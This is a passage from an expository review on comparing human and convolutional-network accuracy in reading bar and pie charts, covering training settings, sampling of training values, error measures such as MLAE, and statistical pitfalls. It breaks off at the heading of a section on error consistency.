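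People had therefore understood some of what they could not write down. They were still far from perfect, and a faint impression can be enough to choose correctly between two options. In the first task, for instance, someone might pick the more speechlike clip without hearing either as speech, so Lepori and Firestone added a second task.

To answer a chart question by typing a percentage, people have to turn what they see into a number. A more sensitive test could show two pairs of bars and ask which pair has the higher ratio. Davis and colleagues considered this method but kept the percentage question because it is closer to how people use charts. That is a good reason in a study of everyday chart reading, but in a study of vision the percentage question puts people at a disadvantage, because the network has been trained to turn bars into numbers on thousands of examples with the correct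 answers.

Machines are also restricted in the answers they can give. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its 1,000 labels, even for a meaningless pattern. One such pattern, which a network labels "crossword puzzle", looks to people like black, white and grey bars on a swirling background. Firestone describes a study in which he and Zhou made people choose from the network's labels for such patterns. People then agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The network's answer was strange partly because it had no "none of these" option.

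### Practice and viewing time

Jiang and colleagues gave their human subjects five practice charts with the right answers, and Davis and colleagues gave theirs eight. Each network in the 2018 and 2025 studies was trained on 60,000 images with answers. People in the Davis study went on to judge 1,200 charts each, but this later practice did little to close the gap because they saw no more right answers.

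However, the people had been looking at things all their lives, while most of the networks started from random weights. Funke and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare how quickly people and machines learn. A person who understands the ratio task after five charts could already see edges and lengths before the first one.

Telling people to judge quickly also leaves them time to measure or calculate. Haehn and colleagues told people not to measure in their heads or with a pencil or finger, yet people averaged 27 seconds an image. People averaged 10 seconds in the study by Jiang and colleagues. In the study by Davis and colleagues, they took 2 hours and 40 minutes for 1,200 charts, or about 8 seconds each, including breaks. That is long enough for several looks and some mental arithmetic, and researchers can't see whether someone at home is holding a finger against the screen.

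A CNN that passes an image through its layers once has no equivalent of viewing time. Funke and colleagues suggest choosing people's viewing time to suit the behaviour under study. To test a claim about what people see at first glance, the experiment could show each chart for a fraction of a second. Firestone points out that this would also be closer to the network's single pass. Several seconds would be more realistic for a claim about how accurately people read charts at work.

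### Which people

Researchers have questioned how they test machines much more than how they choose and score the people they compare them with. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this can lead them to measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Chart-reading studies can also underestimate human ability if subjects are careless or misunderstand the task, which makes it easier for a network to outperform them.

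Reusing old human scores is cheap and links a new result to a well-known one, but researchers must accept the charts, instructions and exclusions of the old study. Collecting new data lets them match these to the network's test, although Jiang and colleagues collected new data and still used different values for people and networks. Online recruitment has made collecting data much cheaper. Heer and Bostock put the cost at about a sixth of the usual laboratory rate of $15 per person, and the time at one to three days instead of two weeks.

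Average accuracy seems to depend little on whether people are tested in a laboratory or online. The 63 online subjects in Jiang and colleagues' study made slightly larger errors than the 1984 subjects but found the same chart types easy and hard. Davis and colleagues found almost the same average error on bar charts as the studies of 1984 and 2010.

Which people are left out can matter more. Of the 200 people who started the Davis study, 118 finished, so the results describe people willing to judge 1,200 charts. The researchers then removed nine people who had often missed by more than 50 points on very easy charts, a sign that they weren't paying attention. Jiang and colleagues removed seven of their 63 subjects for unusually large errors. Excluding people for their errors may remove honest but poor chart readers along with careless ones, which makes people look more accurate.

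Individuals also differ widely. Davis and colleagues tested everyone on bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble charts, repeating each of 20 ratios 15 times so they could tell lasting differences between people from chance. Switching from bar to pie charts added about 2 points to the average person's error. The standard deviation between people was also about 2 points, so changing the person could matter as much as changing the chart. People who did well on one chart type tended to do well on the others, though this relationship was weak for stacked bars and bubbles.

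The average order of the four charts, from best to worst, was bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble. According to the Davis model, only about 22 percent of people would have exactly this order, and 20 to 25 percent would do best with something other than a bar chart. A network that does worse on pie charts than on stacked bars therefore differs from the average person but resembles many individuals. A network that beats the human average may beat the best human readers only slightly or not at all.

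Repeated training runs cannot replace this variety. Jiang and colleagues ran each network five times "as if five individuals" were making the decisions. But runs of one network differ mainly in random starting weights and training images, while people differ in eyesight, experience and strategy.

### What researchers can match

| Part of the test | How to match it | What remains different |
|---|---|---|
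| Values | Use the same pairs of heights, and compare only charts that both sides judged | Nothing, if the charts are identical |
| Image | Draw both versions from one design, with enough pixels for the shortest bar | The eye is sharp only where it is looking |
| Axes and marks | Show both sides the same axes, labels and dots | People already know what an axis is for |
| Question | Round the network's answers to whole numbers, or have both sides choose the higher of two ratios | People have to put what they see into words or numbers |
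| Practice | Report how many examples came with answers | People bring a lifetime of seeing |
| Viewing time | Choose a time that suits the claim, and enforce it | The network has no viewing time |
| People | Collect many new answers per person, and report all exclusions | Training runs are not individuals |

No experiment can remove the differences in eyes and past experience. Pre-training a network on photographs gives it some visual experience, but still images are very different from years of moving around and handling objects. Researchers can still compare how accurately people and networks read the same charts, because that comparison doesn't depend on how either learned.

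## How training decides whether the network wins

The two studies that overturned the 2018 result on the ratio task changed different parts of the training. Cui and colleagues changed the training settings and cut VGG19's typical error on type 1 charts from 11 points to less than 0.1. Jiang and colleagues, in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, kept the 2018 settings but trained on many more bar heights, and VGG19's average error was about 1 point. Because either change put the network ahead of people, it is harder to say why the 2018 attempt failed.

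### The 2018 experiment with new settings

Before training starts, researchers have to choose an optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights. For each weight w, the training program calculates a gradient g, which measures how steeply the error rises as w increases. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, then replaces w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Haehn and colleagues used a version with momentum, which adds up past gradients:

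v ← 0.9v + g, then w ← w − ηv

If the gradient g stays the same for many steps, the velocity v grows to ten times g, so the weight moves faster in a direction that keeps reducing the loss. The learning rate η was fixed at 0.0001 and was not tuned.

AdamW is a newer optimiser that also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount. AdamW also shrinks all the weights a little at every step, called weight decay.

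Cui and colleagues kept the ten bar heights and small black-and-white images of the 2018 study, and trained eight network designs from scratch. To find good settings, they first ran short trainings on a third of the images and gradually narrowed the range of values. They then trained every design with eight combinations of settings, four using momentum and four using AdamW, for up to 500 passes through the images. The table shows their results on type 1 charts, on a scale where a perfect reader would score −3, for VGG19 and for ResNet152, a much deeper network that the 2018 study had not included.

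| Reader | Optimiser | Score (MLAE) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 2018 study | Momentum | 3.51 | 11 |
| VGG19 | Momentum | 1.04 to 1.43 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| VGG19 | AdamW | −2.41 to −1.71 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| ResNet152 | Momentum | −0.61 to 0.72 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| ResNet152 | AdamW | −2.76 to −2.42 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| People, 1984 | – | 1.40 | 2.5 |

Switching to AdamW made the largest difference, cutting VGG19's best error to about a thirtieth. A higher learning rate helped in most cases. The number of images per step hardly mattered, and the type of momentum and the amount of weight decay had no clear effect.

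AdamW can't be the whole explanation, though, because VGG19 trained with the old kind of optimiser already matched or beat people. Something else must have reduced its error from 11 points to about 2. The learning rate is one candidate, since Cui and colleagues searched for good values. They also used different software and divided the images differently, but did not test these changes one at a time.

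Cui and colleagues may have made the task easier by the way they divided their images. Haehn and colleagues kept the ratios in the test images out of the training images. Cui and colleagues split their images into five equal parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, and they don't mention keeping any ratios apart. If the split was random, all 45 pairs of heights would have appeared in both the training and test images. A network could then do well by recognising a pair and recalling its ratio. An error of 0.02 points would fit this explanation, because a single pixel on a 56-pixel bar is worth 1.8 points.

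However, the network also did well when there were far more pairs to learn. Using ResNet152 with AdamW, Cui and colleagues made the task harder in three steps. They doubled the number of possible heights for the marked bars to 20, then let every bar take a random height from 10 to 93, and finally let the marked pair be any two neighbouring bars. The score was still −2.30, or an error of about 0.08 points. Whole-pixel heights from 10 to 93 form almost 3,500 pairs. A network must detect single-pixel differences to tell nearly all of these apart, so it is in effect measuring the bars, even if it has seen most of the pairs before.

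The success extended beyond type 1. On coloured charts with axes and titles, scores for the five types ranged from −2.52 to −1.91, as long as the test charts followed the same design rules as the training charts.

### Four ways of choosing the training values

Jiang and colleagues kept the settings fixed and tested how much the results depend on which numbers appear in the training charts. They compared four rules for choosing these numbers. To illustrate the rules with the whole numbers from 1 to 12, we can reserve 5, 6 and 9 for the test (T) and choose three of the other nine for training (●).

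| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | ● | | | T | T | | ● | T | ● | | |
| Spread out | ● | | | | T | T | ● | | T | | | ● |
| Far from the test values | ● | ● | | | T | T | | | T | | | ● |
| One end only | ● | ● | ● | | T | T | | | T | | | |

The row for the random rule shows one possible draw. The spread-out rule starts with the lowest and highest available numbers, 1 and 12, then repeatedly adds the number farthest from all those already chosen, which here is 7. The third rule takes the numbers farthest from any test value, which tend to form clusters, such as 1 and 2. The last rule takes the smallest numbers available.

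The first experiment used 94 ratio bins. It reserved 19 for testing and 19 for validation, and each rule chose 28 of the remaining 56 for training. Networks trained under different rules were tested on the same set of charts, so a difference in their scores could not come from an easier test. A second experiment applied the rules to the height of the taller marked bar, choosing 24 of 80 heights for training. Each experiment covered all five chart types and two network designs, VGG19 and ResNet50, with five runs per combination, for a total of 200 runs.

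| Rule | Error when choosing ratios (points) | Error when choosing heights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Spread out | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Far from the test values | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| One end only | 0.8 inside the training range, much larger outside | 5.9 |

When the networks trained on 28 ratios, their error did not differ significantly whether those ratios were random, spread out or far from the test values. This is probably because 28 ratios cover the range so densely that no test ratio is very far from a training ratio. The choice of training values mattered more for bar heights. Jiang and colleagues suspect that short bars, which their networks read poorly, caused much of this difference.

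One-sided training was worst in both experiments. These networks read charts well within the range they had trained on, but beyond it their errors grew almost linearly. The errors resemble those of a network that was trained on ratios up to 50 percent and output about 50 for everything higher. Such a network would be 10 points off at 60 percent and 40 points off at 90 percent. Someone who understands that a ratio compares two lengths would not suddenly fail at 60 percent, so these networks had learned something narrower than the general task.

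### From 28 training ratios to three

Next, Jiang and colleagues cut the number of training ratios from 28 to 14, 7 and finally 3, using VGG19 and type 1 charts. The heights of the unmarked bars still varied at random, so even the training set with three ratios contained a great variety of images.

With 14 training ratios, random and spread-out training still gave errors of only 1.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. By seven ratios, training on values far from the test was significantly worse than both. With three ratios, the error rose to 14.6 points for random training and 7.3 for spread-out training.

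A reader who answered 52.5 percent to every chart would be off by 23.5 points on average. Both groups did better, so they had learned something from just three ratios. The spread-out rule produces training ratios of roughly 6, 52.5 and 99 percent. A reader who always answered with whichever of these was nearest to the true ratio would be off by almost 12 points on average. The networks' error was 7.3 points, so they must have given some sensible answers between the ratios they knew. They were most accurate near the three training ratios.

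Random training did worse because three random values often lie close together, leaving much of the range uncovered. An unlucky draw is hardly different from one-sided training. Random training also gave less stable results. Across the four training sizes, the answers of networks with spread-out training correlated at 0.98 on average, compared with 0.72 for random training. When the researchers cut the number of heights instead, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.48.

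Jiang and colleagues explain these results by the training-test distance, which is the average distance from each test value to the nearest training value. With spread-out training in the small example, the test values 5, 6 and 9 are 2, 1 and 2 steps from the nearest training value, an average of 1.7. The average is 2 for the random draw, 3.3 for training values far from the test values and 3.7 for one-sided training.

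Across 80 runs in each experiment, this distance correlated with the networks' error at 0.98 for ratios and 0.94 for heights. The correlation was 0.97 in both of the counting tasks that followed, one with cells in simulated microscope images and the other with nodes in network diagrams. Someone who can train on only a limited number of charts should therefore cover the whole range of values before adding more examples of the same values.

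These correlations are very high partly because the experiment included extreme conditions. The runs go from dense coverage of all ratios to only three ratios at one end of the range, so almost any sensible measure of coverage would separate them. The correlations also use each run's average error, so they don't show how well distance predicts the error on a single chart. And distance ignores whether a test value lies between training values or beyond all of them, which may matter if a network can interpolate but not extrapolate.

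### Against people

For the comparison with people, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on all the ratio bins or heights not reserved for testing or validation, which left 56 bins in one experiment and 48 heights in the other. Their 113 human subjects were 63 they recruited and 50 from the older study by Talbot, Setlur and Anand. The abstract gives a total of 6,825 human judgments, but the 1,575 new ones and 4,903 older ones add up to 6,478.

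| Values varied in training | People's average error | Networks trained on the full range | Networks trained on one end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios | 0.056 (5.6 points) | 0.013 (1.3 points) | Better than people overall, worse outside the training range |
| Heights | 0.058 (5.8 points) | 0.019 (1.9 points) | Worse than people overall |

When the networks were trained over the full range, their errors also varied much less between chart types than people's did. Training on 56 ratios instead of 28 did not significantly improve the results, so the networks did not need every available ratio to outperform people. Training on 48 heights gave better results than training on 24.

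Networks given one-sided training on heights narrowly lost their advantage over people. Their error averaged 5.9 points in the earlier experiment, compared with 5.8 for people. On ratios, the networks with one-sided training still did better than people overall. However, the researchers analysed ratios with the logarithmic measure from 1984, which leaves out the largest quarter of the errors and reduces the influence of the large errors that remain. That favours a reader who is nearly perfect on half the charts and far off on many others. Ratio by ratio, people did better than these networks on the ratios left out of the training.

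The main result was not entirely new in 2025. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Are Machines more Effective than Humans for Graphical Perception Tasks?*, Jiang, Chao and colleagues had already reported that networks' errors were up to three times smaller than people's, and that the networks were significantly less accurate on values outside their training range.

In both 2025 papers, the winning networks had advantages that the people lacked. Cui and colleagues selected the best of many settings, and Jiang and colleagues chose training values that covered the test range. The results therefore show that a well-trained network beats an average person on familiar kinds of chart.

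### Why the 2018 networks failed

The two papers explain the 2018 result differently. Cui and colleagues attribute it to the settings, which the 2018 study had not tuned. Jiang and colleagues say one reason was that the ten bar heights gave the networks too few different pairs to learn from.

Each paper also contains evidence against the other's explanation. Cui and colleagues kept the ten heights and still succeeded, so a small number of heights does not make the task unlearnable. Jiang and colleagues state in an appendix that they reused the 2018 model configuration, and they did use the same kind of momentum, learning rate, number of images per step and stopping rule. The main difference was a limit of 100 passes instead of 1,000, which could only have held their networks back. The 2018 settings can therefore produce a good chart reader.

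The errors in the table are for VGG19, except in the bottom right cell, which is for ResNet152. The studies measured error in slightly different ways, so only the large differences matter.

| | Ten bar heights | Many bar heights |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 settings | 11 points (Haehn and colleagues) | About 1 point (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Tuned settings | 0.06 to 2.6 points (Cui and colleagues) | 0.08 points (Cui and colleagues) |

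Only the combination of ten heights and the 2018 settings failed. Most likely, the two problems made each other worse and fixing either one was enough.

This may have happened because the network learned to recognise particular pairs of heights without learning to compare bars. Ten heights give only 45 pairs, and if 60 percent of them went into training, a network saw about 27. Its error on the validation images, which had other ratios, would then have stopped falling early, and the training program would have ended the run. Jiang and colleagues observed something similar in their networks, which trained for an average of 67 passes with 28 ratios but only 29 passes with three. This would also explain why five times as many images did not help in 2018, since the extra images used the same ten heights. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

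Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 test ratios were close to the training ratios, which should have made the test easy, so the distance between them can't explain the failure. Their explanation has to rest on the number of pairs, but their own experiments never went as low as 27 pairs. Each of their ratio bins contains 34 pairs on average, so even three bins provide about 100. To test the explanation, they would have had to train on the ten heights.

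A third possibility is a programming error. The code for the 2018 study is on GitHub under the name Rhoana, with an undated warning that the researchers were investigating "a potential bug" in the from-scratch training of VGG19 and Xception. The page does not include their findings, and neither of the 2025 papers mentions the warning. A bug could have affected the score of 3.51, but it would not explain the whole failure, because the perceptron, LeNet and the pre-trained networks ran from a separate program and also did badly on the ratio task. VGG19 trained from scratch was the most accurate network on single marks, so any bug did not stop it from learning that task.

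To settle the question, someone would have to run the 2018 code unchanged, confirm that it still fails, and then change one thing at a time: the heights, the learning rate, the optimiser and the way of dividing the images. Neither 2025 paper reports such a test.

### What a failure shows about a kind of network

A single CNN that reads unseen bar charts to within a point proves that CNNs can do so, whereas one that fails shows only that one design did not learn the task from one set of images with one set of settings. Haehn and colleagues trained many networks, but this did little to strengthen their conclusion about the ratio task, because all the networks used the same settings and all those on the ratio task used the same ten heights.

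Before concluding that a kind of network can't do a task, researchers can check whether it fails on its training images or only on new ones. If it does badly even on the training images, the optimiser may have missed a solution that other settings might find. If it does badly only on new images, it has probably memorised the training images, and more varied training values might help. Cui and colleagues compared the errors on training and new images during training and found that they fell together. The 2018 paper shows how training progressed for bar and pie charts, but not for the ratio task.

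A failure is better evidence about a kind of network when it persists across reasonable changes in training. The failure outside the training range is therefore stronger evidence than the failure of 2018. Jiang and colleagues found it in two network designs, for both ratios and heights. With better settings, Cui and colleagues' network was still off by more than 16 points on type 1 charts when the bars were shorter or taller than any in training. But the evidence covers only a few designs trained only on charts, and a network trained differently might stay accurate further outside its training range.

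Which network design does better may also depend on the training settings. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, ResNet152 beat VGG19 with either optimiser. Jiang and colleagues found that VGG19 beat ResNet50, a smaller relative of ResNet152, but suspected that this had more to do with their configuration than with the designs. The 2018 advice to start with VGG19 may therefore have been good only for the settings used then.

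The problem has come up again with newer networks. Poonam and colleagues trained vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another instead of relying on local filters. They used a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.0001, as in 2018. Their best transformer scored about 4.72 on the ratio task, no better than random guessing. They do not report trying other optimisers, so this score is weak evidence that transformers can't compare two bars.

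## Scoring people and networks on one scale

Most comparisons of people and networks on charts report MLAE, which Cleveland and McGill devised to score quick, rounded answers from 51 people. A network can be nearly exact on most charts and far off on a few, in which case it may appear better than a person on one measure and worse on another.

### Three measures of error

Let e be the size of an error in percentage points, so that an answer of 55 to a true ratio of 60 has e = 5. Three common measures average these errors differently:

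- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the plain average of e.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of e².
- MLAE is the average of log2(e + 0.125) over the middle half of the answers, sorted from the smallest error to the largest.

Suppose a reader makes these eight errors:

| Error (points) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log2(error + 0.125) | −3 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 1.64 | 2.36 | 3.02 | 3.60 | 4.91 |

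The errors add up to 61, so the MAE is 7.6. The MSE is 143, and more than three quarters of it comes from the 30-point error. The MLAE uses only the four middle errors (2, 3, 5 and 8), whose logarithms average 2.03. Averaging all eight logarithms would give 1.72.

Cleveland and McGill used a logarithm to measure relative error. On this scale, an increase in error from 2 points to 4 counts about as much as one from 10 to 20. They added 0.125 to each error because some errors were very close to zero, where a logarithm falls towards minus infinity. With this addition, an exact answer scores −3. They averaged only the middle half of the scores, called the midmean, because a few people were often far off.

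The effect of each choice shows up when one answer in the example changes:

| Measure | Original errors | Best answer off by 1 instead of 0 | Worst answer off by 60 instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 7.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| MSE | 143 | 144 | 481 |
| Log average, untrimmed | 1.72 | 2.12 | 1.85 |
| MLAE | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Without trimming, adding one point of error to the best answer raises the log average three times as much as adding 30 points to the worst. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* cites the log average's emphasis on small errors as the reason for using mean absolute error (MAE) in its first two studies, which tested different training values. Jiang and colleagues also didn't trim answers in those studies, because someone using a network in practice may not know which ones to discard.

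Their third study compared networks with people, using the same measure as the earlier human studies for each task. They scored ratios with MLAE, to match the scores from 1984, 2010 and 2018, and bar heights with MAE, to match Talbot, Setlur and Anand.

### Converting scores back into points

To convert an MLAE into percentage points, raise 2 to the power of the score and subtract 0.125.

| MLAE | Points | Example |
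|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | No error at all |
| −2.76 | 0.02 | Best network of Cui and colleagues, type 1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | – |
| 1.40 | 2.5 | People in 1984, type 1 |
| 3.51 | 11 | VGG19 in 2018, type 1 |
| 4.7 | 26 | Random guessing |

The same difference in score can correspond to very different changes in error. The best two scores for ResNet152 with a high learning rate and AdamW, −2.76 and −2.42, differ by 0.34, which corresponds to only 0.04 points of error. At the other end of the scale, the same difference, from 3.51 to 3.17, corresponds to 2.4 points.

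The converted figure is a typical error, usually lower than the MAE. In the example with eight errors, the MLAE converts to 4.0 points, while the MAE is 7.6. The five human scores from 1984 have an average MLAE of 2.01, which converts to 3.9 points, and the people tested by Jiang and colleagues had an MAE of 5.6 points. Some of this gap comes from comparing a typical error with a plain average, so the two figures don't show that chart readers have got much worse since 1984, although the later group did do slightly worse on the log measure too.

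For the single-mark experiment, Haehn and colleagues report an average MLAE of 1.598 and an MAE of 2.903. Converting 1.598 back into points gives 2.90, so the reported MAE is almost certainly the converted log score rather than a true average of the errors. A true average would normally be higher, since the errors varied widely between networks and encodings.

### Mistakes with units

The 0.125 in the formula is in percentage points, so the errors have to be too. Networks usually output ratios between 0 and 1. On that scale, the average human error of 5.6 points is 0.056, and log2(0.056 + 0.125) is −2.47. That would put the average person ahead of the best VGG19 that Cui and colleagues trained, which scored −2.41. The correct score for an error of 5.6 points is 2.52.

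If answers on a scale from 0 to 1 are not converted to percentages, the largest possible error, 1, scores only 0.17, well below the 1984 subjects' 1.40, so anyone could beat them. Any score above 0.17 therefore shows that the answers were converted. Cui and colleagues report scores between 1.04 and 1.43 for VGG19 trained with momentum, and around 4 on unfamiliar charts, so their very low scores are not a unit mistake.

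The formula that Jiang and colleagues print omits the conversion to percentages, although they define the network's answer and the true value elsewhere as ratios. They must have converted the numbers before scoring, because their human scores are close to those from 1984. But anyone who used the formula as printed would get the wrong result.

Cui and colleagues make a similar mistake with the squared error. They write that an MLAE of 0 corresponds to an MSE of about 0.76, which is right in squared percentage points (0.875 squared is 0.77). But they train their networks on ratios between 0 and 1, where the same error gives an MSE of about 0.00008.

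Answers in other units need to be rescaled before they are scored. In *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with Multimodal LLMs*, Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues asked language models that accept images to estimate areas of up to 5,026.55 square units and curvatures of up to 0.088. Without rescaling, an area error of 1 percent of the range would score about 5.7, worse than random guessing on a scale of 0 to 100, but even a curvature error as large as the whole range would score −2.2. Haehn and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every quantity to the same range.

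The same experiment shows why logarithms are useful. One model answered a volume question with 30,000,000, although the prompt had set a limit of 8,000. Among 55 answers, this one would add more than 500,000 to the MAE but only about 0.45 to an untrimmed log average. MAE works best when answers have firm limits, such as when people have to type a number between 1 and 99.

### What trimming removes

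Trimming was reasonable in 1984 because it removed people who had misread a particular chart but kept every chart. For each chart, Cleveland and McGill averaged the middle half of the 51 people's log errors. They then took a plain average over the ten charts of each type, so a chart that most people misread still raised the score.

A single network gives only one answer per chart, so a researcher who trims has to trim across charts, which removes the charts the network reads worst. Suppose a network is off by 0.1 points on eight charts and by 40 points on the other two. The middle half contains only good answers, so the trimmed MLAE is −2.15, or 0.1 points. The untrimmed log average would be −0.66, or 0.5 points, and the MAE would be 8.1 points. The network is far better than people on the trimmed MLAE and worse on the MAE. On a test of 20,000 images, trimming a quarter at each end can exclude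 up to 5,000 failures from the score.

Published formulas often leave it unclear whether the researchers trimmed. Cui and colleagues write out the average over the middle half, but they say the estimates are ordered, not the errors. Sorting by estimate would discard the lowest and highest answers instead of the best and worst ones. Haehn and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both use the word "midmean" in the text but print only the logarithm of a single error. One caption in the 2018 paper calls the measure a "mean". Readers need the code or the raw answers to tell which version a score comes from.

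Cleveland and McGill also counted large errors separately, so these were reported despite the trimming. In the position-length experiment, 136 of 2,550 judgments had a log error above 4, or about 16 points. In the position-angle experiment, 219 of 4,080 did, and such errors were 7.3 times as frequent for angles as for positions. A similar count for networks would show whether a low MLAE comes with rare but serious failures.

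### Training on one measure and testing on another

Researchers in all three CNN studies trained their networks to reduce squared error but scored them at least partly on log error. Cui and colleagues explain that training on a log measure would bias the gradients. The slope of log2(e + 0.125) is 1.28 at an error e of 1 point and 0.048 at an error of 30, so training would adjust the network 27 times as strongly for a nearly correct reading as for a badly wrong one. With squared error, the adjustment is 30 times as strong for the badly wrong reading.

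This mismatch can greatly worsen a network's log score when its estimate is uncertain. Suppose the network has narrowed a ratio to 20 or 80 percent, each equally likely. To minimise squared error it should answer 50, which is always off by 30 points and gives a log score of 4.91. A reader who always answered 20 would be exactly right half the time and off by 60 points the other half. This would double the MSE but lower the log score to 1.46, close to people's score on type 1 charts.

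People don't answer with an error formula in mind. Some may pick a likely value and others a safe value in the middle. A network that has learned only part of the task may therefore get a worse log score than a person who knows no more but guesses differently. Once the network is accurate to within a point or so, this difference in guessing hardly matters, because the network has little uncertainty left.

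### What counts as one observation

A network can read 20,000 charts in a test, but all the answers come from one observer. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of its average is 2/√20,000, or 0.014 points. This is only the precision with which the test measured that one training run. Another run with a different random start might change the average by far more.

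Cleveland and McGill faced the same problem, since each person judged every chart and a careless person would be off on many of them. They drew 51 people at random from their 51 subjects, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to calculate confidence intervals. Because they drew people rather than individual answers, each person's answers stayed together. This method, called the bootstrap, gave an interval of 0.79 to 1.15 for the difference between angle and position, which means position was between 1.7 and 2.2 times as accurate as angle.

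In the 2018 study, the unit changed from test to test. Haehn and colleagues don't always name it, but the degrees of freedom, which in these tests are the number of units minus the number of groups, make it possible to work out:

| Comparison | Number of units | Probable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Six networks on single marks | 54 | One network's average on one encoding |
| Accuracy on bars and pies | 112 | One run |
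| Speed of learning bars and pies | 2,240 | One training pass within a run |
| Five bar chart types | 30 | One network's average on one type |
| People with and without frames | 50 | One person in one condition |

The test of learning speed is the least sound. It appears to count 20 passes from each of 112 runs as independent, although each pass starts with the weights from the previous one. Networks probably do learn bars faster, since all six showed the same pattern, but the test exaggerates how certain this is.

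Jiang and colleagues recognised that so many answers could produce false discoveries, so they grouped each network's answers by the heights of the two marked bars and treated each group as one trial. For example, a network's answers to 30 different images with marked bars of 19 and 45 pixels would count once. In the experiment on bar heights, the degrees of freedom suggest even larger groups, with 80 units per condition for type 1 charts. That would be consistent with five runs of 16 test heights each.

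Grouping removes repeated answers to nearly the same question, but it doesn't make the groups independent. If one run trained badly, all its groups will have large errors. The human data have the same problem. In one test of chart type, the degrees of freedom imply 4,887 units, almost as many as the 4,903 judgments in the older study, but only 50 people made those judgments.

Repeating the training shows how much results vary by chance, but only from the factors that change between runs. Cui and colleagues based their confidence intervals on five trainings, each of which left out a different fifth of the images. Any two trainings shared three quarters of their images, so the results probably varied less than they would have with five new sets. For type 1 charts, Jiang and colleagues report intervals of 0.7 points for people and 0.2 for networks on the ratio task. They describe this as lower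 uncertainty in the networks, but people differ from one another in many more ways than networks trained from different random starts.

A large test can also make a trivial difference statistically significant, and effect sizes help identify such cases. Jiang and colleagues use η², the share of the variation in errors that a factor accounts for. They treat values below 0.01 as no effect and values of 0.14 or more as a large effect. In the height experiment, VGG19 beat ResNet50 with a p-value of 0.017, but η² was below 0.01, so the difference hardly mattered. For the difference between people and networks, η² was 0.22 on ratios and 0.06 on heights. These values depend on which networks the researchers include, so adding one that does badly can change them even if people's answers stay the same. Effect sizes also do not correct for answers that are not independent.

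A multilevel model accounts for the dependence between one person's answers by estimating an average error for each person together with the average for the whole population. Cleveland and McGill had thought that modelling this dependence would be "a substantial chore", but *The Risks of Ranking* did it with modern software. The same method could group a network's answers by run, and runs by design, though researchers would need many runs.

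### Rescoring old human data

Researchers who want a different measure of human accuracy need the individual answers, because they can't calculate it from the MLAE. In the example with eight errors, an MLAE of 2.03 fits an MAE of either 7.6 or 11.4. The raw answers from 1984 are not public, so Jiang and colleagues had to copy a plot from the original paper for their comparison. Their own human data are available online, as are those of Davis and colleagues. The Rhoana page also links to the trained networks and results of the 2018 study.

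Individual answers are also needed to check whether people and networks misread the same charts. They help in building models that predict the size of an error on a particular chart. Long (2026) points out in *Computational Models of Visualization Perception* that rankings of encodings cannot predict this.

The rule for rescoring is to put the raw answers of people and networks through the same calculation:

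1. Convert all answers and true ratios to percentage points, and calculate the true ratios from the bars as drawn. An exact answer should then score −3.
2. Report the scores with and without any people or runs that the researchers exclude.
3. Average over people or runs for each chart, and only then over charts. Trim across observers, never across charts.
4. Give the MAE and the share of errors above a fixed size, such as 16 points, next to the MLAE.
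5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole people and whole runs.

Where only a published MLAE survives, researchers can still score the network by the original procedure and compare the two on that measure alone.

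## Checking whether people and networks make the same errors

Two readers with the same average error can misread completely different charts. Suppose a person and two networks read six charts, with errors of these sizes in percentage points:

| Reader | Chart 1 | Chart 2 | Chart 3 | Chart 4 | Chart 5 | Chart 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Network A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
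| Network B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Network A does badly on the charts that the person finds hard, so a designer could use its errors to predict which charts people will misread. Network B does worst on the charts that the person reads best, so its errors would predict the wrong charts.

### Rankings and correlations

The simplest comparison ranks encodings or chart types by average error and checks whether the order is the same for people and networks, as Haehn and colleagues did in 2018. A short ranking can match by chance, though. Five chart types have 120 possible orders, and a random order has a 4 percent chance of matching people's order exactly or with one pair of neighbours swapped.

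A ranking can also depend on how the network was trained. In the ratio experiment in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, VGG19 with random training values read type 1 charts better than type 5, as people do. In the height experiment, it read all five types about equally well. Even if a network and a person both do worst on type 5, they may misread different type 5 charts.

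Correlating the sizes of the errors chart by chart gives more detail. The correlation can range from −1 to 1. It is 0.89 between the person and network A, and −1 between the person and network B. It ignores how large the errors are overall, so a network whose errors were always a tenth of the person's would have a correlation of 1. It also ignores whether each error was too high or too low, so researchers who want to know whether people and networks share a bias should correlate the errors with their signs kept.

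### Error consistency

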